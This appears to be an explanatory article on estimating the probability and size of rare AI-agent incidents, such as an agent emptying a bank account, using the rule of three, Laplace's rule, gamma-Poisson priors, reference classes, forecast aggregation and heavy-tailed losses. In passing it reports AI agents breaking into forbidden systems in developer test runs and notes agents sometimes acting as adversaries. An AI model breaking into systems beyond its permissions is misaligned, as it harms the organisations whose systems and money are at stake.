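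Suppose AI agents have been able to make payments from companies' bank accounts for three years, and none has emptied an account by mistake. An insurer wants to know how likely it is that one will in the fourth year.

### The rule of three

Dividing zero events by three years gives a rate of zero, which would make the event impossible. The insurer can instead calculate how high the rate could be before three years without an event became surprising. At a rate of λ, the chance of no events during an exposure of *T* is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the insurer, the limit is one event a year, so three years without an event don't rule out a chance as high as 63% of at least one in the fourth.

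Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

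The same calculation applies to agents. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs, so another company would need about 141,000 runs without a break-in to show that its agents were no worse.

The upper limit is not a best estimate. Regulators use the rule of three to say how common a drug's side effect might be when it did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. For instance, if none of 300 patients has the side effect, the limit is one in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

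### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

To get a probability instead of a limit, the insurer needs a prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that, before any data, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the chance of an event in one trial. After *S* events in *N* trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then

(S + 1) / (N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with an event and one without. If each year counts as a trial, then after three years without an event, the probability of one in the fourth year is 1/5, or 20%.

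The answer changes if the insurer counts months instead. After 36 quiet months, the chance of 12 more is 37/38 × 38/39 × … × 48/49, which simplifies to 37/49. The chance of an event in the fourth year is then 24.5%.

| Length of a trial | Trials so far | Chance of an event in year four | Chance of three quiet years, before any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3 | 20% | 1 in 4 |
| Month | 36 | 24.5% | 1 in 37 |
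| Day | 1,095 | 25.0% | 1 in 1,096 |

The difference arises because each choice of unit implies a different prior, as the last column shows. Laplace's rule always starts with a 50% chance of an event in the first trial, so counting in days assumes a 50% chance on the first day.

The gap can be larger over longer periods. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. The chance of one in the next decade is 33% if each trial is a decade, but 48% if each trial is a year. They recommend a continuous-time formula in which, after a period *T* without an event, the chance of none during a further period *t* is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Laplace's rule approaches this answer as the trials get shorter. For the insurer, the continuous-time formula gives a 25% chance of an event in the fourth year, whatever the unit.

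### The gamma-Poisson formula

Sevilla and Erdil's formula for zero events is a special case of the gamma-Poisson model. In this model, events occur independently at a constant but unknown rate λ. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, which in its simplest form gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1). A smaller shape parameter *a* puts more weight on low rates.

Observing no events in exposure *T* multiplies each weight by e^(−λT), which makes high rates less likely. The average rate is then *a*/*T*. To forecast a further exposure *t*, we average the chance of no events, e^(−λt), over all the remaining possible rates. The result is (T/(T + t))^a, so the chance of at least one event is

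1 − (T / (T + t))^a

With three years behind us and one ahead, *T*/(*T* + *t*) is 3/4. If *a* is 1, the chance of an event is 25%. If *a* is 0.5, a common choice known as the Jeffreys prior, it is 1 − √0.75, or 13%. *a* can be thought of as the number of imaginary events added to the record. If *a* were 0, the formula would give a 0% chance forever, so a forecaster with no events has to choose an *a* above 0.

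With zero events, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the probability. The choice of prior matters much less once events have occurred, because the formula adds their number to *a*. For example, automated trading had two clear losses of $100 million in 21 years. The formula gives an 11% chance of another in the next year if *a* is 0.5, and 13% if *a* is 1.

The formula also allows for the possibility that the true rate is very low, which matters most over long periods. With *a* equal to 1, the insurer's average rate is one event every three years. Treating that rate as certain would give a 96% chance of an event within ten years, but the formula gives 77%.

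### When agent use grows

The calculation so far gives every year equal weight. If companies use payment agents much more each year, calendar time is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose use triples every year, from 1 unit to 3 and then 9, with 27 expected in the fourth year. Past exposure, *T*, is then 13 units and the fourth year's exposure, *t*, is 27, so *T*/(*T* + *t*) is 13/40. The chance of an event in the fourth year becomes 43% if *a* is 0.5 and 68% if *a* is 1.

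The probability is higher because the fourth year will contain twice as much activity as the first three combined, not because the agents have become more dangerous. If the fourth year passes without an event and use triples again, the chance for the fifth year is still 67% with *a* equal to 1. With constant use, the chance would fall from 25% in the fourth year to 20% in the fifth. A clean record is therefore much less reassuring when use is growing quickly.

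The result depends on how fast use grows. If the use of payment agents only doubles each year, the chances fall to 32% and 53%. Growth in use is hard to measure for agents. Even for driverless cars, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that US federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven. The kind of growth also matters, because a million repetitions of the same small payment add less relevant exposure than a thousand payments in unfamiliar systems.

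### When the hazard changes

More capable agents may do more harm per run, while better safeguards may reduce it. The formula can allow for this by multiplying each year's use by its relative hazard, which is that year's hazard per unit of use divided by the first year's. The sum of these products is the effective exposure. The sum over past years replaces *T*, and the sum over future years replaces *t*.

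| Assumption | Effective exposure so far | Effective exposure in year four | Chance if a = 0.5 | Chance if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use and hazard | 3 | 1 | 13% | 25% |
| Use triples yearly | 13 | 27 | 43% | 68% |
| Use triples and the hazard per unit rises by half each year | 25.75 | 91.1 | 53% | 78% |
| Use triples, but agents could not have emptied an account before year three | 9 | 27 | 50% | 75% |
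| Use triples, but the hazard per unit falls by five-eighths in year four | 13 | 10.1 | 25% | 44% |

The fourth row covers a case where banks limited agents to small payments for the first two years. The event was impossible during those years, so its absence then is no evidence of how likely it is now. A forecaster should start counting when the event first became possible, which may be well after people started using agents.

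The reduction in the last row matches the fall from about 80% to 30% between Claude Mythos 5 and two newer models in Anthropic's recreated break-in. This reduction is only an illustration, because a result from one test may not apply to payments. The insurer can't estimate such a multiplier from its own record of zero events, so it has to use other evidence, such as tests or near misses, and should try several values.

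### When incidents take time to become public

"Zero so far" means zero known so far. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, that is much stronger evidence of a low burglary rate than if only 10% respond and say the same. A recent period is like a survey with few responses, because companies have not yet disclosed many of the incidents that occurred in it.

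To correct for this, the forecaster can multiply each period's exposure by the share of its incidents that would be public by now. Suppose that 60% of incidents become public by the end of the year in which they happen, 90% by the end of the following year, and all of them a year later. For payment agents whose use triples yearly, the calculation is:

| Year | Use | Share of incidents that would be public by now | Exposure that counts |
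|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Total | 13 | | 9.1 |

The clean record covers only 9.1 units instead of 13. This raises the chance of an event in the fourth year from 43% to 50% if *a* is 0.5, and from 68% to 75% if *a* is 1. With constant use, the chance would rise less, from 25% to 29% if *a* is 1, because less of the exposure would be recent.

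The event may also have happened already without being disclosed. Any incidents in the remaining 3.9 units of exposure would still be undisclosed, so the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (9.1/13)^a, or 16% if *a* is 0.5 and 30% if *a* is 1. An insurer covering losses from past years would need to include this chance.

The correction works differently if the question is whether an event will become public in the fourth year. Some older incidents will become public that year, but some new ones will stay hidden until later. In this example the two effects almost cancel out, and the chances return to 43% and 68%. A forecaster who corrected the past exposure but forgot that future incidents will also be disclosed late would overestimate the probability.

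The delays are hard to estimate because known break-ins by AI agents took from a few days to about eight months to become public. Measured delays also tend to be too short because they leave out incidents that are still secret. If a third of account-emptying incidents never became public, the record would cover only about 6.1 units, and the chance of an event in the fourth year would be 57% or 82%, depending on *a*.

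The count also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Similarly, nobody can disclose an AI agent incident until someone notices it, and Anthropic found the break-ins only by searching its logs.

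### Choosing a prior from several classes

Laplace's rule and the simple gamma-Poisson formula use almost no background knowledge, which can lead to absurd results. With *a* = 1, the gamma-Poisson formula gives a building that has stood for one month a 50% chance of coming down within the next month. The prior should include our knowledge that buildings usually last for decades.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a way to do this to forecast when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. He objected that Laplace's rule, counted in years from the start of AI research in 1956, implied a 91% chance of success in the first decade, when ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

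Davidson replaced the 50% starting point with a probability for the first year of research, and used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | Implied chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
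| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson had the best data on mathematical conjectures but considered that class the least relevant. He combined the classes by judgement and chose a starting chance of 1 in 300 per year, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Sixty-four years of failure lower that chance only to 1 in 364. This gives about a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. After also considering growth in researchers and computing power, Davidson reached a final estimate of 8%. That number is out of date, and he deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, but the method is still useful for events with no direct precedent.

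In the gamma-Poisson formula, a reference class can enter as extra exposure *b* before the record begins:

1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

The prior's average rate is *a*/*b*. Suppose the insurer sets *a* to 1 and uses the trading record's rate of 0.1 a year, which makes *b* ten years. With constant use, the chance of an event in the fourth year is then 1 − 13/14, or 7%. The worm record's rate of 0.2 a year makes *b* five years and gives 11%. Both are far below the 25% from the formula without a reference class. These lower figures are an improvement only if the class resembles payment agents well enough.

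Growing use makes the conversion harder, because the worm rate is per year and the agents' exposure is in units of use. An insurer would have to decide what level of agent use one year of worms corresponds to. If it corresponds to the first year of agent use, *b* is 5 units, and the chance of an event in the fourth year is 60%. If it corresponds to the third year, when use was nine times as high, *b* is 45 units and the chance is 32%. Davidson had a similar problem when he counted researchers' work instead of years. He assumed that his yearly estimate applied to a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research. Since AI research was growing by about 11%, he raised the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

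Forecasters who weight several priors should also update those weights as years pass without an event. Suppose the insurer gives equal weight to the worm prior and to a more pessimistic prior that averages one event a year, both with *a* equal to 1. If use stays constant, the chance of three years without an event is 62.5% under the worm prior and 25% under the pessimistic one. After three such years, the weights become 71% and 29%, and the chance of an event in the fourth year is 14% instead of the 16% that equal weights would give.

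Davidson shows that keeping the weights fixed leads to a contradiction. Suppose a button is equally likely to be one that has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or one that never makes a sound. Fixed weights give a 25% chance of a sound on every press, and so a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. This is higher than the 50% chance that the button can make a sound at all.

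The event may also be impossible, for example because banks have a safeguard that always works. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses a version of Laplace's rule that allows for this, and Davidson likewise gives some weight to AGI being impossible. If the insurer starts with a 20% chance that no agent can ever empty an account and uses the worm prior otherwise, three years without an event raise that 20% to 29%. The chance of an event in the fourth year is then 8%, compared with 11% under the worm prior alone.

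### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

The methods so far require a description of the event. A forecaster may also want to know how likely the next incident is to be something nobody has described. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives their estimate in its simplest form:

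chance that the next case is of a new type = number of types seen exactly once / total number of cases

Suppose a database contains 60 agent incidents. Four common types, such as deleted files and leaked data, account for 52 of them. Two other types have two incidents each, and four types have one each. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type is 4/60, or about 7%.

Removing one incident from the database shows why this works. Someone who knew only the other 59 would find it new only if none of them shared its type. Four of the 60 incidents meet that condition.

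If the estimate of a 7% chance per incident is right and people report 30 more incidents next year, the chance that at least one is of a new type is 87%. Most new types may be minor, since the method does not measure how much harm an incident causes.

The estimate is also rough when there are few cases. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 16%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a more cautious bound that holds no matter how common or rare the types are. With 60 incidents, it guarantees only that the true chance is unlikely to be more than 22 percentage points above its average for databases of that size. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 7,500 incidents.

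The choice of categories matters even more. The estimate would fall to zero if an editor moved the four unique incidents into the common types, and rise to 100% if the editor described every incident in enough detail to make it unique. A forecaster using OWASP's ten broad categories, which covered all of Kumar and colleagues' in-scope records, would find little chance of a new type. The forecaster should choose categories that matter for a decision, such as whether an incident would need a different safeguard, and fix them before counting.

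*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes the usual assumption that the cases are a random sample from a single unchanging distribution. This is reasonable for genetic variants, where biologists use the method to decide how many more genomes to sequence, but agent incidents fit the assumption poorly. Journalists prefer unusual stories, so the record contains too many unique cases and the estimate is too high. New models and new uses also create types of failure that were impossible before, which makes the estimate too low. As with base rates, repeated incidents with one cause should count once.

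A forecaster can test how much these problems matter by estimating the chance of a new type from the first 40 incidents, then counting how many of the next 20 were of a type absent from the first 40. If the estimate was 10% but six of the 20 were of new types, the method probably doesn't account for changes in how people use agents or what the agents can do.

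## Weighing several classes together and estimating size

Different reference classes usually give different probabilities for the same event. The forecaster then has to combine them, and the method can affect the result as much as the records do.

### What each class is good for

| | Computer worms | Trading failures | Power reactors | Driverless cars | AI agents' own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
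| Speed | Minutes to days | Minutes | Hours to days | Seconds | Hours to days |
| Spread | From machine to machine | Between programs that react to each other | Between reactors on one site | Little, though many cars share software | Between agents that can communicate |
| Adversary | Usually | Rarely | No | No | Sometimes the agents themselves |
| Ability to halt | Poor | Good for exchanges, worse inside a firm | The reaction stops quickly, but the fuel still needs cooling | Good, since a company can withdraw its cars | Good on the developer's own servers |
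| Reporting | Uneven, with weak loss estimates | Good for large losses | Mandatory | Partly mandatory | Patchy and often late |
| Exposure figure | None | None | Reactor-years | Miles | Runs, but only within single companies |
| Most useful for | Size | Frequency of large accidental losses | Size, and frequency per unit of exposure | Timing after a launch | Frequency of small incidents |

No reference class is best for every estimate, so a forecaster can use trading failures to estimate how often large accidents happen and computer worms to estimate how far one might spread.

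Large worm outbreaks, large trading losses and core melts have each happened about 0.08 to 0.2 times a year. These similar rates give a forecast weaker support than they seem to, because each rate depends on how many computers, traders or reactors there were. The estimates may differ widely once the forecaster adjusts them for the number of agents in use.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

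As a hypothetical example, suppose that after this adjustment the reactor record gives a 2% chance of a certain kind of loss next year, the trading record 10% and the worm record 40%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives about 17%.

Another method is to average the log-odds, which gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three estimates become 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.115, which converts back to a probability of about 10%.

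The two methods differ mainly in how they treat very low estimates. If the reactor record gave 0.02% instead of 2%, the average probability would barely change, to 16.7%, but the log-odds method would give 2.4%. If the forecaster entered 0% for a class with no events, the log-odds method would give 0% regardless of the other classes.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which low estimates deserve this influence. A monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives almost no chance to the bed they checked and about 50% to each of the others. Averaging their probabilities leaves the third bed at 50%, while averaging log-odds gives it a more sensible 95%.

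*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the simpler method, averaging probabilities, when one source is right and nobody knows which. If one expert gives 1% and another gives 10%, and they are equally likely to be right, the chance is 5.5%. Averaging log odds would give 3.2%. A commenter replies with a case where averaging probabilities fails badly. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, so the average makes a ticket look like a bargain. The forecaster therefore needs to remove clearly wrong estimates before averaging.

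Averaging probabilities is the better default for combining reference classes, because they are usually more like rival models than like experts who each have different evidence about the case. A 2% estimate from reactors doesn't mean that anyone has examined AI agents and found them safe. Averaging log-odds is more defensible for combining the final judgements of several well-informed people, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that it typically does better on real forecasts.

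Even log-odds averaging can be too cautious when people have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50% for a coin of unknown bias landing heads, and each sees one flip come up heads. Each should now estimate 67%. If they saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be 67%, but if they saw different flips, it should be 75%. Some forecasters therefore extremize, meaning they push the average further from the starting point. There is little reason to do this with reference classes, because two records of other technologies are not two independent observations of AI agents.

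Both methods also have a logical flaw, and no formula avoids both flaws. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that with fixed weights, averaging probabilities and then updating on new data gives a different answer from updating each source first and then averaging. Averaging log-odds avoids this, but the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three possible outcomes and 25% to each of the others, averaging log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

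For longer forecasts, it is best to convert each class's chance to the period in the question before averaging. If the yearly chances in the example stay constant, the three classes give 18%, 65% and 99% over ten years, which average to 61%. Averaging the yearly figures first and then extending the resulting 17% over ten years would give 85%. The 61% figure is right if one of the classes is right, because a low-risk class stays low-risk for the whole decade.

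### Treating the classes as a sample

A hierarchical model treats the known classes and AI agents as draws from a wider population of technologies, whose risks vary around a common centre. We can roughly estimate that centre, and how much the risks vary, from the known classes.

In the example, we can fit a bell curve to the three log-odds, treating its centre and width as unknown and ignoring the uncertainty within each class. The middle estimate for agents is again about 10%, with a 50% chance that the true figure lies between 2% and 37% and an 80% chance that it lies between 0.3% and 84%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives a 25% chance of the loss. This is higher than the simple average because agents could be riskier than any of the three classes, and their true figure could be up to 90 percentage points above 10% but at most 10 points below it.

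This method is defensible if the forecaster has no reason to think agents are riskier or safer than a typical member of the population. It also needs a fair number of classes, because with only one or two, the forecaster has to assume how much risks vary. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, show how much this assumption matters by using one earlier study of a drug for a rare childhood disease to predict the result of a new trial. Under their main assumption, the 95% range extended a factor of 5.6 above and below the earlier result. Halving the assumed variation reduced the factor to 3.1, and doubling it raised the factor to 24.

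Even with many sources, the average can depend on the shape of the curve fitted to them. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, compared two common shapes. For power cuts at nuclear plants, where 23 sources broadly agreed, the average rate was 0.09 a year with one shape and 0.10 with the other. For failures of digital control equipment, where the sources differed widely, the average was 0.09 with one and 1.1 with the other. The median for these failures changed much less, from 0.011 to 0.007, as did the 95th percentile, from 0.43 to 0.55. When classes disagree this much, the median and a high percentile are more reliable than the average.

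### Choosing the weights

Weights can matter more than the averaging formula. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, switching from averaging probabilities to averaging log-odds reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.122 to 0.116. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced it from 0.130 to 0.116.

One approach is to weight past cases by similarity. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a case-based theory of decisions in the 1990s, in which people judge an option by the results of similar choices in the past. Applied to probabilities, the idea gives

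probability = total similarity of the cases where the event happened / total similarity of all cases

In the earlier example of security tests, suppose one of the 12 agent tests and 40 of the 2,000 human tests led to an attack on a forbidden target. If a human test counts a tenth as much as an agent test, the estimate is 2.4%. If it counts a hundredth as much, the estimate is 4.4%, and if it counts a thousandth as much, the estimate is 7.4%. The theory makes the judgement explicit, but the forecaster still has to decide how similar the cases are. A large class can outweigh a small one even if each case in the large class counts for little.

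A hierarchical model limits this problem, because more data about one class can't remove the uncertainty about how much classes differ. In Röver and Friede's example, an earlier study of 70 patients provided only as much information about a new trial as 26 patients in that trial would have.

Another approach is to weight sources by past accuracy. In risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, experts give ranges for quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as they should, and those who do badly enough get no weight. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts failed a standard statistical test of their accuracy. Performance weights had the best overall score in 26 of the studies, and equal weights in three. These comparisons are biased towards performance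 weights because analysts set and tested the weights on the same questions, but performance weights also did better on questions held back for testing.

Reference classes are harder to score because there are few past agent losses to test them on. A forecaster can at least update the weights as time passes, as the insurer did with its two priors. After three years without the loss, equal weights on the three classes become 50%, 39% and 11%, and the average falls from 17% to 9%. If the loss instead happens in the first year, the worm record's weight rises to 77% and the average to 33%.

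Equal weights are the simplest choice when there is no good evidence for other weights, but the resulting average depends on how the forecaster divides the classes. Splitting worms into two classes that each give 40% would raise the average from 17% to 23% without any new information.

| Weights for reactors, trading and worms | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17% | 10% |
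| 50%, 25%, 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 23% | 15% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 33% | 28% |

The forecaster can also reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the classes fits. Medical statisticians do something similar when they use old trials to interpret a new one. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes mixing the prior from past trials with a much vaguer one. If the new data conflict with the old trials, the vague prior lets the estimate move further toward the new data.

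### Reporting the spread

A forecaster who reports only "17%" hides the classes' range of 2% to 40%. If all three classes had given about 17%, the forecast for next year would be the same, but the chance of at least one incident over ten years would be about 85% instead of 61%. Three years without an incident would also barely change the annual forecast, because there would be no low-risk class to give more weight.

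The spread also affects what people should do. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance of a loss is above 5%, and the estimates are 2%, 10% and 40%, the decision depends mainly on whether agents resemble reactors in the ways that keep accidents rare. Investigating that would be more useful to the company than arguing over whether the average is 10% or 17%, since both are above 5%. A good forecast therefore includes the estimate from each class, the weights and the combined figure.

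### Heavy tails and the largest past loss

Forecasters need to estimate how far a loss might exceed $100 million, as well as the probability that it does, because losses often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. NotPetya, for example, probably cost more than the combined total for all the other worms with loss estimates in the earlier table.

A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution. Among losses above a threshold *K*, the share above a larger size *x* is

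(K / x)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In Sornette and colleagues' data on nuclear incidents, losses ten times as large were about a fifth as common, which makes α about 0.7. The table shows what different exponents would mean for losses above $100 million.

| α | Share above $1 billion | Share above $10 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
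| 0.7 | 20% | 4% | Infinite |
| 1.15 | 7% | 0.5% | $770 million |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | $200 million |

An infinite average means that the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as new disasters occur, without settling. Real losses have a limit, but it is hard to know what it is. With α at 0.7, losses above $100 million average about $720 million if no loss can exceed $10 billion, and about $3.5 billion if the limit is $1 trillion. The median is between $250 million and $270 million in both cases, so it is a steadier guide to a typical large loss, though it does not reflect the size of the rare disasters that could bankrupt an insurer.

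More data may not help much. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, variables with an exponent of 2.5 or less are practically unpredictable because their averages are too unstable. The review warns that even a huge sample of operational losses, which come from failures of a company's staff or systems, can be little better than an anecdote. Knight Capital's trading loss was an operational loss.

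The largest past loss is a poor ceiling for future losses, though people often treat it as the worst case. A forecaster who capped worm losses at Code Red's estimated $2.6 billion before 2017 would have been too low by a factor of about four when NotPetya struck. If the next ten losses come from the same distribution as the past ten, there is a 50% chance that at least one will exceed the previous record. With α at 0.7, half of record-breaking losses are at least 2.7 times the old record, and a fifth are at least ten times the old record.

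For AI agents, the past record may be even less informative, because companies keep giving them access to more money and more systems. Dutch flood planning offers a better approach. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) notes that the Netherlands builds its dykes to withstand the floods that models of extremes predict, as well as those on record. For an agent, the equivalent of the water level might be the most money it could move, or the most systems it could reach, before anyone stopped it.

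### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that skill at yes-or-no forecasts is little evidence of skill at handling real harm. He describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. In an example with invented numbers, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. The trader is right to forecast a rise, but betting on a fall makes sense because the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

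The same problem affects forecasts of disasters. Taleb shows that if losses follow a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing more than $100 million is α/(α − 1) times the $10 million found by multiplying those two numbers. With α at 1.15, it is about $77 million. He compares a bet on a "disaster" to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness costs to treat.

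Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. If many companies switched to one well-protected AI model, break-ins might become rarer, but a single weakness could affect all of them at once. A forecaster who tracked only the number of break-ins would report that the risk had fallen, even if expected harm had risen.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Philip Tetlock warned that using yes-or-no bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous. They later disagreed about the implications. In their 2020 paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo dismissed the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade". They were criticizing Tetlock's research on superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in such tournaments.

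Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, never to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose events with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Better forecasts of small events can still warn of large ones, as when a minor naval clash makes a war more likely.

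Tetlock and colleagues also argued that focusing on worst cases doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and separating those from serious ones requires judging how likely they are. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that they expected the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and nobody had tested how rare events must be before it disappears.

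Taleb, Richman and colleagues were not persuaded, and in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) they asked what a military planner would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. They also showed that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the loss.

Taleb is right that a single probability can't describe the harm, which matters a great deal to insurers. But his argument is weaker for precautions that take little effort, such as cutting a test network off from the internet, where a rough probability is enough. The example of 15% and 17% also favors his side. Tetlock and colleagues instead ask what a US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

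Both sides accept that a forecast of size should cover the full range of outcomes. For agent incidents, a forecaster can estimate the chance that losses exceed each of several thresholds. Suppose they put the chance of a loss above $100 million at 10% and above $1 billion at 2%. This implies an α of 0.7 and, if the same pattern continues, a 0.08% chance of a loss above $100 billion.

That last figure is very sensitive to the estimated chance of exceeding $1 billion. If that chance were 1%, the chance of exceeding $100 billion would be 0.01%, and if it were 3%, it would be 0.27%. Few people could defend 1% over 3%, yet the choice changes the chance of a loss above $100 billion by a factor of 27. Forecasters should therefore give a range for the tail exponent too, and show how the chance of the largest losses varies across it.

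## How forecasting tournaments have done on new events

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them after the deadline. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives examples from August 2020, such as whether Benjamin Netanyahu would stop being prime minister of Israel before 2021. Each question concerns a one-off event, but contestants are usually advised to start from how often roughly similar events have happened. Tournaments are therefore one of the few tests of how well people use reference classes for one-off events.

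### Brier scores and rare events

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − x)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each AI model's score with the score from always giving the base rate.

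The Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses on the others scores about 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate for the rare events could get the same score by sorting the even-odds questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance. A company worried about a first disastrous agent failure would much rather hire the forecaster who can predict rare events, but it couldn't identify that forecaster from the scores.

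Calibration can also be a misleading measure of how useful a forecast is. If 100 people could become pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the front-runners wins. This forecast is far more useful, although its calibration is worse, since 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance won.

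### What the Good Judgment Project showed

The Good Judgment Project, the best-known tournament team, competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The project recruited thousands of forecasters and each year gave the top 1% the title of superforecaster, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

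The gap between the groups is more informative than either group's score. In the second year, 44 superforecasters forecast 123 events, of which 23 happened. Someone who knew in advance that 19% of the events would happen, and gave each one that probability, would have scored 0.152 on the scale above.

Doing well in one tournament season is weak evidence of skill. In the simulated 100-question tournaments in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), luck mattered so much that the winner could easily be only the 100th or 200th most skilled forecaster. The Good Judgment Project reduced this problem by reselecting its top performers each year, since people who did well only by luck are unlikely to keep doing so.

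The project's results apply to a fairly narrow set of questions. Each question had to be specific, have a deadline and produce a clear answer, and few concerned very unlikely events. Elections, ceasefires and changes of leader also have many precedents. Longer-range forecasts are harder to check, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that many historical ones were too vague to judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are a poor fit for extreme risks, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term outcomes that stand in for long-term ones.

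### Calibration at low probabilities

Checking forecasts below 5% takes many questions. By the rule of three, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

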